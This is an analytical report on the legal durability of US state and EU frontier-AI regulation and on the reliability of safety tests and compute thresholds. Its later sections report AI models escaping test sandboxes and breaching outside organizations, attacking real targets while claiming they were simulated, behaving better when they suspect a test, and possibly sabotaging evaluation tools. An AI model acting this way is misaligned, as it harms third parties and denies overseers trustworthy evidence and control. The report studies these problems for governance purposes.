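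*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is closer to AI. A California law required social media companies to report to the state whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they enforced those rules. California argued that the companies were only describing their own policies. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed. It reasoned that requiring a company to say whether and how it defines hate speech makes it take a position on a political controversy. The court applied strict scrutiny and ordered the trial judge to block that part of the law, and California later agreed not to enforce it.

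A challenger to SB 53 would say that the safety plan works the same way. The company has to describe how it defines the point at which a model could cause a catastrophe, even if it regards such catastrophes as science fiction. The challenger would also cite the Ninth Circuit's 2024 decision in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, which upheld an order against another California law. That law made online companies assess in writing how their services might expose children to harmful material. The judges thought this requirement forced the companies to give opinions on which speech was harmful.

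California has several good answers. The plan SB 53 requires is about the company's own product and procedures, unlike the abortion notice. The law does not make a company call its models dangerous, so a developer that thinks the risk is negligible can say so and explain why. Both 2024 cases concerned companies' opinions of their users' speech, while most of the plan concerns weapons, hacking and loss of control. The Ninth Circuit has upheld some safety disclosures on disputed subjects, including, in 2019, a Berkeley notice about mobile phone radiation. In 2023, however, it rejected a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because most regulators did not think the chemical caused cancer.

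A newer ruling on climate reports suggests which disclosure requirements the court may allow. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reported that on November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It temporarily blocked the requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risks. Business groups had challenged the laws as compelled speech. The requirements the court allowed cover figures a company can measure, while the blocked ones depend more on estimates and predictions. By that standard, SB 53's duties to report incidents and to state whether outside evaluators took part look safe. The summaries of catastrophic risk look more vulnerable, because a company that writes one is predicting harm that has not happened.

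If a court applied strict scrutiny, preventing mass deaths would surely count as a compelling reason. California would have more trouble showing that the public has to read the plan, since a company could send it to state officials in confidence, as it already does with its reports on internal use. If California lost, SB 53 would probably survive in part because it has a severability clause. The confidential reports, incident deadlines and whistleblower protections could all continue without the published plan.

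Illinois takes a further legal risk by making companies publish their auditors' findings, including any material departures from the law. In 2014 an appeals court in Washington held that regulators could not make companies announce on their websites that their products were not "conflict free", meaning free of minerals that finance war in central Africa. An auditor's finding that a company missed a deadline is more factual than such an announcement, and listed companies already have to publish audits of their accounts. The law firm Akerman observes that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to check whether a developer follows its own plan. Illinois's audit fills that gap, so if a court struck it down, the state would lose the most useful part of what it added.

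### The lawsuits from xAI

Elon Musk's company xAI has brought all three of the main recent cases against state AI laws. Its first suit, filed on December 29, 2025, challenges California's AB 2013, which took effect three days later and requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train generative AI systems. xAI calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). Its case relies on free speech and on the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, which protect property and due process.

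In early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The law firm Jones Walker cautions that he ruled only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, not that the law is constitutional.

The appeal depends largely on whether the summaries are commercial speech. If they are, California can use the more lenient tests. The state called them "classic commercial speech" in its July brief because they help customers choose between products (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). Courts sometimes define commercial speech as speech that only proposes a sale, which would exclude the summaries, but a supporting brief in *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026) argues that the category is wider. The Knight Institute at Columbia University, a free-speech organization, also supports California,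 and its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that transparency laws can break up the developers' monopoly on information about their systems.

Three judges heard the case on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision by November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Their ruling will probably be the best guide yet to SB 53's chances, because the same court would hear a challenge to SB 53. A win for xAI based on trade secrets would do SB 53 little harm, since it lets developers black out trade secrets. A win based on compelled speech would be much more serious, because a summary of training data is about as factual as an AI disclosure can be, and a safety plan is harder to defend.

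The second suit, filed on April 9, 2026, challenged the Colorado AI Act of 2024. That law required companies to take reasonable care that AI systems used in decisions about jobs, housing, loans and schooling did not discriminate. xAI claimed that the Act violated free speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague, and denied equal protection (Cooper, Weaver et al., 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

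The Justice Department joined the lawsuit on April 24, the first time it had gone to court against a state AI law. It made only the equal protection argument, claiming that the Act pushed developers to discriminate to avoid unequal results and openly permitted discrimination when the aim was diversity. The department did not mention interstate commerce, the first ground on the task force's list. An equal protection argument would not work against the frontier laws, which do not concern race or sex.

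Colorado barely defended the Act. Its governor and attorney general had both criticized it before the lawsuit, and legislators had postponed it. The attorney general agreed not to enforce it against xAI until the court ruled on a request for an injunction, which xAI would file only after the state finished writing its rules. GW now lists Colorado among the states that have rolled back or narrowed their laws. No judge appears to have ruled on whether the original Act was constitutional, so the retreat was a political failure, though a lawsuit helped cause it. A state whose leaders supported the law would have been more likely to defend it. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act by a large majority, and California has defended AB 2013 through an appeal.

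The third case concerns a Minnesota law against "nudification", the use of AI to make realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs, with a penalty of $500,000 per violation. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, X.AI sued on July 27, 2026, nearly three months after the governor signed the law and five days before it took effect. The company argued that the law was an overbroad restriction on the content of speech. The judge refused emergency relief on July 31 because the company's delay suggested that the harm was not immediate. On September 4, the judge refused a preliminary injunction for much the same reason, and the company appealed that day. The judge also found that the public interest tipped "steeply" toward the state, but did not discuss whether the law violates the First Amendment.

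Timing would also matter in a challenge to the frontier laws. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, so a developer that asked a judge to suspend it now would have to explain the delay. The developer could still bring an ordinary lawsuit and hope to win in a year or two. New York's Act and Illinois's registration duty both start on January 1, 2027, so anyone who wants to block them before then has less than four weeks.

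## Is the European Union's regime legally safer?

The EU built its regime for advanced AI in two steps. In January 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive, created an AI Office by its own decision. In June 2024 the EU's legislators passed the AI Act, which gave the Commission rules to enforce and the power to fine developers who break them.

### An office by decision, powers by statute

On its own, the decision that created the EU's AI Office is about as easy to undo as the one that founded the US center. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) places the Office in the department for digital policy, staffs it with officials already working there, and funds its operations from an existing EU program. The Commission noted that it might revise the decision once the Act had passed, and it could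 do so without a vote in the European Parliament.

The Act protects the regulatory powers more than the AI Office. It gives them to the Commission and defines the Office as one of the Commission's functions, so if commissioners dissolved the Office, developers would still owe the same duties to the Commission. Only a new law could take the powers away. The Commission would have to propose it, and both the Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote, would have to approve it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, also entitles the Office to adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so a court could hardly order a larger budget.

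The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow. The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the treaty on the EU's functioning, which lets legislators harmonize national laws so that the single market works. A provision on data protection supports a few rules on biometric surveillance. Article 114 has limits. In 2000 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled a directive that banned most tobacco advertising, partly because banning advertisements on café parasols and ashtrays did not help trade between countries.

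An AI developer could similarly argue that rules about catastrophic risk concern safety and not trade. This argument would probably fail, because the Court has since accepted laws whose main purpose is public health, as long as they also remove or prevent obstacles to trade. Developers sell the same model in all 27 member states, and without an EU law each state could set its own rules for it.

### What the AI Office can demand

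Anyone who sells a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk", must also test them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

To enforce this, the Commission can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model, or hire outside experts to do so, through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

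Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. The duties had already applied for a year, but providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The July amendments gave the Office two powers over AI systems that the model rules do not contain. Both powers cover products such as a chatbot built by the company that trained the underlying model. The first lets officials enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and seal its offices. The second lets them impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies.

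### Four months of enforcement

The Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents model developers in the EU and had found the Office very cooperative until then. The letters were titled "Simple request for information". In the amended rules on AI systems, that phrase means a request a company may decline to answer. The rules on AI models make no such distinction, and a developer that ignores a request risks a fine.

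More than 30 developers received requests, according to the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some questions concerned copyright. Others followed two incidents from the summer, in which an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. On September 11 a Commission spokesman warned that officials could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

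Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By late November the Commission had also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

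Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer, carried out a compulsory model evaluation or restricted a model.

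The proceedings would test a gap in the Act, which does not cover research, testing or development that takes place before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told Euronews that this excludes both incidents, because they happened during tests. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The Commission could also argue that the Act's exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but nobody planned the escapes as real-world tests. It could cite the Act's preamble, which expects developers of the riskiest models to manage risks over a model's whole life, but the preamble is not legally binding. Its case would be much stronger if the models involved were already on sale. If the Commission lost, the Act would remain intact, but a court would have ruled that it does not cover the most alarming incidents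 so far.

Enforcement also depends on what developers tell the Office. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check companies' claims about compute and test results. The Future of Life Institute publishes Uuk's newsletter and campaigns for strict AI rules.

### Rebutting and changing the threshold

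The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will meet it (European Commission, *Article 52*). Meta would have had to notify the Commission about Llama 3.1 if the rule had applied when it trained the model.

A developer can rebut the presumption by showing, in arguments sent with its notice, that because of its specific characteristics the model exceptionally does not present systemic risks. According to the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the Commission must reject arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated, so the burden of proof falls on the developer. A developer might succeed with a large model trained only to forecast the weather, although such a model might not count as general-purpose. The Commission can also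 designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risks, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientists, using criteria such as the number of users. The developer can later ask the Commission to reconsider.

The Commission can change the number without a new law by adopting a delegated act, a measure through which legislators let it amend minor parts of a statute. Under *Article 97, EU AI Act*, the act takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by three more. At the growth rate that Heim and Koessler reported, the largest training runs would double in size in those six months.

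The Commission would find it harder to strip the law of its effect this way than the US Treasury did with company ownership reports. The copy of Article 51 published by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy, allows only changes necessary for the thresholds "to reflect the state of the art". Raising the threshold to exempt everyone would be hard to defend on that basis. Either the Parliament or the Council could block the change, and if both let it pass, any member state could sue without having to show that it was harmed.

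### How a case reaches the EU courts

A company that receives a binding decision from the Commission has two months to ask the General Court, the EU's lower court, to annul it. Judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The company can also argue that the part of the Act on which the decision is based is invalid. Appeals go to the Court of Justice and can only be on points of law.

Challenging the Act directly is much harder. Governments and EU institutions had about two months from publication to sue, and none appears to have done so. That period ended in autumn 2024 for the Act and in October 2026 for its amendments. Companies can almost never challenge a statute this way, because they must show that it singles them out. A company can still dispute the Act's validity in a national court, which can refer the question to the Court of Justice at any time.

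Challenging an EU decision in court does not suspend it, and EU judges seldom order a suspension. In September 2023, Amazon won a suspension of its duty under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to publish an archive of its advertisements, but the Court of Justice reversed it six months later. An AI developer could not count on an order like the ones that judges in Texas used to block company ownership reporting across the United States.

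No challenge to the AI Act's validity or to a decision of the Office appears to be pending. In 2024 a Bulgarian court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the Act in a dispute over a phone company's automated bills, but it did not question the Act's validity.

### Who may hold the power

EU law limits delegating power to outside bodies more strictly than current US law does. The leading case is *Meroni* (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, let two private bodies run a scheme in which steelmakers paid a levy to keep down the price of scrap metal. When the High Authority ordered Meroni, an Italian steel company, to pay, the company sued and won. The Court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive tasks that it can supervise, but not discretion wide enough to amount to making policy.

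The Court softened this rule in 2014. An EU law allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority, an independent agency, to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) in an emergency. The United Kingdom argued that the agency had too much discretion and that Article 114 could not support such a power. One of the Court's advisers agreed about Article 114. The judges rejected both arguments because the agency could act only against a serious threat that national regulators had not dealt with, had to consult others first, and could impose only temporary bans.

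Neither case threatens the AI Office as it stands, since the Office is part of the Commission, which got its powers directly from legislators. *Meroni* matters more for outside testers. A contractor may test a model, but the Commission has to decide for itself whether the results justify a recall. The 2014 ruling suggests that legislators could turn the Office into an independent agency and let it restrict models, provided they defined the conditions precisely.

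### When a whole law falls

The worst European precedent for the Act is *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). A 2006 directive made phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. The records showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. Ireland challenged the directive on the ground that it was really about crime, not the single market, and lost in 2009.

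A campaign group and thousands of Austrians then challenged the directive for violating the rights to privacy and data protection. The Court declared the whole directive invalid from the day it had taken effect. The directive covered people with no link to crime, did not limit which officials could see the records, and required no judge or independent body to approve access. One of the Court's advisers had recommended keeping the directive in force while legislators repaired it, but the judges did not follow this advice. The EU still had no replacement a decade later.

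A similar legal challenge to the AI Act's model rules would be weaker. The Commission collects information from a few dozen companies about their own products, not from hundreds of millions of people about their private lives. It must state why it wants the information, keep trade secrets confidential and hear a company before acting against it. The Act's parts are also easier to separate. EU courts, too, can strike down part of a law and leave the rest in force, and a ruling against the rules on police use of face recognition, for instance, would not affect the chapter on models.

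### The wrong legal form

The Commission is more likely to lose in court for using the wrong procedure than for lacking the power to act. The Digital Services Act makes large platforms pay for their own supervision, with fees that depend on their number of users. The Commission included its method for counting users in the decisions that set Meta's and TikTok's fees. In September 2025 the General Court annulled those decisions because the Commission should have laid down the method in a delegated act, which the Parliament and the Council could have blocked.

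The judges found no serious fault with the method. They kept the decisions in effect for up to twelve months so that the Commission could redo them properly, and the companies got no immediate refund. The US Supreme Court delayed the effect of its rulings in the election commission and bankruptcy cases for the same purpose.

The AI Office could make the same mistake. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines under which a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, images or video. The Act does not contain this threshold. Guidelines may explain how officials interpret the law, but a developer that the Commission fined for ignoring them could argue that they had in effect amended the Act.

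The code of practice for model developers carries a similar risk. Independent experts drafted it, and most leading developers signed it, though Meta refused. The July amendments removed the Commission's power to make it binding across the EU, and their preamble describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". To fine Meta, the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act itself. Signing does not guarantee that a company will be found compliant, because only official technical standards bring a presumption of compliance. The Commission had not yet requested any such standards for models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

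Draft rules on the Office's procedures may also attract lawsuits. They would let six kinds of investigative step restart the five-year limit on fines, up to a total of ten years (Rijo 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Companies could see the evidence against them only through outside advisers. In 2022 the General Court annulled a €997 million competition fine on the chipmaker Qualcomm, partly because the Commission had undermined the company's right to defend itself by keeping poor records of meetings with other companies.

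### What the legislators delayed

No court has struck down any part of the AI Act, but legislators postponed much of it before those provisions applied. The European Commission proposed the changes in November 2025 in its *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Parliament and the Council approved them in June 2026, and they took effect on July 27, six days before the rules on many "high-risk" uses of AI were due to start.

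| Rules | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 | 4 months |
| Fines for developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged | None |

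The official reason for the delay was largely technical. Companies were supposed to follow detailed standards from two European standards bodies, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's briefing lists only one finished standard by October 2026. Many national regulators were not ready either. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real" and mostly bought the EU time (Raposo 2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*). Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a postponement does not change.

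So legislators have disrupted the regime more than judges have, with a sixteen-month delay and no annulments. That is partly because the courts have had almost nothing to review. The Commission took two years from opening its first case under the Digital Services Act, against X, to imposing a fine in December 2025, and the General Court's review then takes years more. If proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic open this winter, a judgment on a fine is unlikely before 2030.

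The delays also did not affect the part of the Act that matters most for advanced AI. Legislators did not change the threshold, the duties on model developers or the date for fines, and they gave the Office more powers. That makes the EU regime legally safer than anything the US federal government has tried. It is also politically safer, because no single official can revoke it.

Companies that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office about its developer, and the scientific panel can raise an alert, but the Commission can still choose not to act. If it dropped the OpenAI and Anthropic cases in January, the organizations their models hacked could protest, but a judge would be unlikely to order an investigation.

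## How likely are the tests and thresholds themselves to fail?

The AI Office in Brussels has firmer legal powers than any American body, but before it can use them it has to work out which models are dangerous. Officials everywhere do this by testing what a model does and by counting the computation used to train it. The evidence on both methods from 2025 and 2026 is mostly discouraging, though much more so for some uses than for others.

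### What a test can establish

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a company's network. An alignment evaluation tests how a model tends to behave, for instance whether it deceives its users when that would help it finish a task.

A capability test that finds a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a realistic copy of a corporate network, comes close to proving that the model has it. A test that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because the testers may have given the model poor instructions or too few tools, or stopped too soon.

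Suppose 20 of every 100 new models have a dangerous hacking ability, and a test detects it in 60% of the models that have it. The test catches 12 and misses 8. Of the 88 models that pass, 8 are dangerous, or about 9%, so a pass roughly halves the chance that a model is dangerous. A test that detected 95% would leave one dangerous model among the 81 that pass. Nobody knows the real detection rate of the tests that governments use, because measuring it would require knowing independently which models were dangerous.

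Another problem for alignment tests is that bad behavior may be rare. In July 2026 the UK's institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

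Nine runs out of 43 was enough to establish that something was wrong. But if the institute had seen no such actions in 43 runs, the true rate could still have been nearly 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even after 300 clean runs, the rate could be as high as 1%. For a model used on similar tasks a million times a day, that would mean up to 10,000 incidents daily.

Testers also have to guess which situations to try. UK AISI warned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios in an earlier alignment evaluation of Anthropic's models, and that the models may have known they were being tested.

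### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is when a model recognizes or suspects that it is being tested. The statistics above all depend on the model behaving the same way in a test as in ordinary use, so evaluation awareness could undermine a clean result no matter how many runs it is based on.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and showed them to 12 models. After each transcript they asked up to five questions, such as whether the conversation served a real task or an assessment. A model that answered "test" to four questions out of five gave that transcript a score of 0.8.

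The researchers then calculated how often each model would give a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen transcript from real use. Guessing would give a result of 0.5, and perfect judgment would give 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three American companies' families, the newest model did best.

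These figures are less precise than they look. Li and colleagues found that about 11% of the variation in scores for real-use transcripts came from which model had written them, and that every judge rated one Claude model's transcripts as the most like real use. Questions that worked well on one model could also understate another's ability by up to 0.08, which is more than the improvement across OpenAI's three releases, from 0.78 to 0.83. The researchers chose questions separately for each model to reduce this problem. They treat their results as an upper limit, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted.

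Models do think unprompted about whether they are being evaluated. On December 2, 2026, UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the episodes in one of the institute's tests.

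A model can consider whether it is being tested without acting on the answer. Anthropic tried to measure how often models do act on it by using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, on transcripts from its own automated audits. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, a judge found that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic did not report whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a regulator cannot tell from the 43% figure how far to discount the audit.

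Evaluation awareness also appears in models from outside the leading American companies. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes eight experiments on 37 open models from seven families, in which signs of awareness persisted after the researchers reworded the prompts. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months. This matters for the US center because all of its published assessments since June have been of Chinese models.

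#### Does suspicion change what models do?

Researchers disagree even about the direction of the effect. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The tests were long tasks in which a model encountered a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models made the safe decision less often in the tests than in real use, so the tests were too pessimistic. OpenAI published the study and stands to gain from that conclusion, but one experiment in the study is harder to dismiss. Telling a model that it was under evaluation made no significant difference to its behavior, but telling it what the evaluation measured made a large difference, and a false description shifted the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

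Eight days later, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported a more worrying result from a small experiment. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at one task, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The new model also cheated on an ordinary task that had a flawed scoring system but no deliberate trap. The author ran these tests in a couple of days and calls the work very tentative.

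The two results may be consistent, since the added line named what the benchmark measured, the kind of information that mattered in OpenAI's experiment. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) supports this reading, arguing that different suspicions affect behavior differently, so a single overall rate of awareness is a poor guide. A rate such as 96% therefore shows that the problem is common, but not how badly it distorts the results.

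Testers still have some chance of catching a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test. If a model recognized 80% of tests, roughly the best score in *EvalDetectBench*, it would be caught in one test out of five. If its failures to recognize tests were independent, it would have about a 1% chance of getting through 20 different tests unnoticed. They probably aren't independent, because tests tend to resemble each other. Each generation of models also recognizes more tests.

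Bad behavior in a test is also informative even when the model believes the setting is artificial. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the UK institute's investigation of its July incident, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that real people would be harmed. Models from other companies behaved similarly. The investigators advise testers to treat such behavior as important evidence of a failure and not to excuse it because the model thought it was in a simulation.

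Evaluation awareness does the most damage to clean results from alignment tests, which are the results a government would most like to rely on. The trend is also faster than specialists expected. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how auditing and monitoring might get harder. Seven months later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that some of the properties it tracks were weakening "faster than we anticipated".

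### Does training compute still pick out the dangerous models?

A compute threshold has a more limited purpose than a test, because it only has to identify which models need attention. It can fail by including too many models or by missing dangerous ones, and both kinds of error are growing.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. The count seems to date from mid-2025, so the number must be higher now. The first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws, was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, forecasts how many models will exceed the EU threshold.

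| Threshold | Count | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 33, probably by mid-2025 (Epoch AI) | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 (GovAI) |
| 10^26 FLOP | First model in February 2025 (Epoch AI) | About 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030 (Epoch AI) |

Epoch AI warns that its forecasts probably leave out some models, because companies publish less about models that have fallen behind the leaders.

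These numbers weaken one of the main arguments for thresholds. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends them partly because only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year. That was true of runs above the 10^26 threshold in early 2025. If the largest runs have kept growing fourfold a year, they are now more than ten times the size of the run that trained the first model to cross that threshold, and a model just above it is well behind the leaders. But the number of companies above the threshold is growing more slowly than the number of models, and the state laws reserve their heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue. So the extra models mostly add paperwork for the same few companies.

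Missing a model is the more serious error. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Suppose the amount needed falls threefold a year, roughly the pace researchers estimated for language models up to 2023. A capability that took 10^26 operations would take about 10^25 two years later, and less than 4 × 10^24 after three years. A model with that capability would then fall below both thresholds, even if nobody was trying to avoid them.

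Distillation speeds this up, because a small model trained on a larger one's answers inherits much of its ability at a fraction of the cost. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a particular purpose, typically adds less than 1% to the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The state laws count this added compute, but another 1% would bring a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations to only 6.06 × 10^25, still far below the threshold, however much the model has improved.

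The third weakness of training-compute thresholds is that they miss computation at the time of use. A model that works on a problem for longer, or tries several answers and picks the best, can perform better than its training compute would predict. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of about four operations used to run models for every one used to train them, and expects the ratio to rise. It recommends including this computation in any measure of what a model can do, but *Beyond Training* notes that no existing regime attaches a duty to it.

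A threshold on computing during use would be awkward to apply, because a developer knows before release how much computing it used for training, but not how much its customers will let the model use. Regulators could still require tests of a model with a generous computing allowance.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker goes too far, for now, in concluding from problems like these that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6, the models that alarmed Washington in 2026, came from two of the largest developers, and it would be surprising if any of them fell below either threshold. The most capable models still tend to be among the most expensive to train. The danger comes from models that match them a year or two later at a tenth of the cost, especially if anyone can download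 the weights.

Outsiders also have difficulty checking how well compute predicts ability. When a company does not disclose its training details, Epoch AI estimates the compute from the model's benchmark scores. A study that used those estimates to show that compute predicts benchmark scores would be partly circular. Regulators can demand the real figures, but they have to rely on developers to report them accurately.

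### Time, access and staff

Sound methods would not help an institute that had no time to apply them. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes research on more than 30 advanced systems over two years, or about one every three and a half weeks. If Epoch AI's forecast is right, that rate would be nearly enough to cover every model above 10^26 FLOP so far, but about 170 more will follow by 2030, or more than one a week. The American center has less money than UK AISI to keep up with them. Transformer reports that a House bill would raise the center's funding to $20 million a year, the most the Appropriations Committee allows, and that an earlier draft proposed $100 million.

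Testers may also get an earlier version of a model than the one released. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, a post on LessWrong, notes that the early Mythos Preview that the British institute first examined differed substantially in ability from the final version. Under Trump's June order, the government has at most 30 days with a model, and the developer may still be training it during that time. Even an accurate assessment of the early version can therefore be out of date by the day of release.

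The reliability of tests also depends on how much access evaluators have. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that examining only a model's answers gives at most a preliminary view of dangers such as deception, because models increasingly recognize tests. Outside evaluators would need to examine the model's internal workings, as Anthropic did to get its figure of 43%. Apollo evaluates models, so it would benefit from better access, but the evidence on evaluation awareness supports its argument. Developers guard their weights closely, and an institute has little to bargain with under a voluntary scheme.

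Testing has itself become a source of risk. After the Mythos 5 incident, UK AISI paused its most dangerous cyber evaluations, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute could resume most of its work around October 1, about eight weeks after it reported the incident. If a law had given officials a fixed 30 days to test each model, any model that arrived early in the pause would have gone through without those tests.

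Private testers have had the same trouble. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. In each, the model's instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup mistake had connected it to the open internet. The same evaluation company built all four exercises.

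Institutes could save staff time by having models do more of the testing, as developers already do. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both helped debug the systems that evaluated them, and warns that a model with bad goals could sabotage such tools. There is no evidence that either model did so. But an institute with a few dozen staff will find automation hard to resist, and it will have to use models from the companies it is testing.

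Most safety testing happens inside the companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims rest entirely on tests by the developers or by contractors they pick. This overstates the case, given the British institute's work, but it is a fairly good description of the evidence that companies will put in the safety plans the state laws require.

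### What government testing has found

Despite these problems, government testers have repeatedly made important findings. The British institute found vulnerabilities in GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that developers use its findings to strengthen their safeguards. This kind of testing is the least affected by whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, because a tester who gets past a safeguard has found a real vulnerability either way. The developer can then try to fix it and ask the tester to try again.

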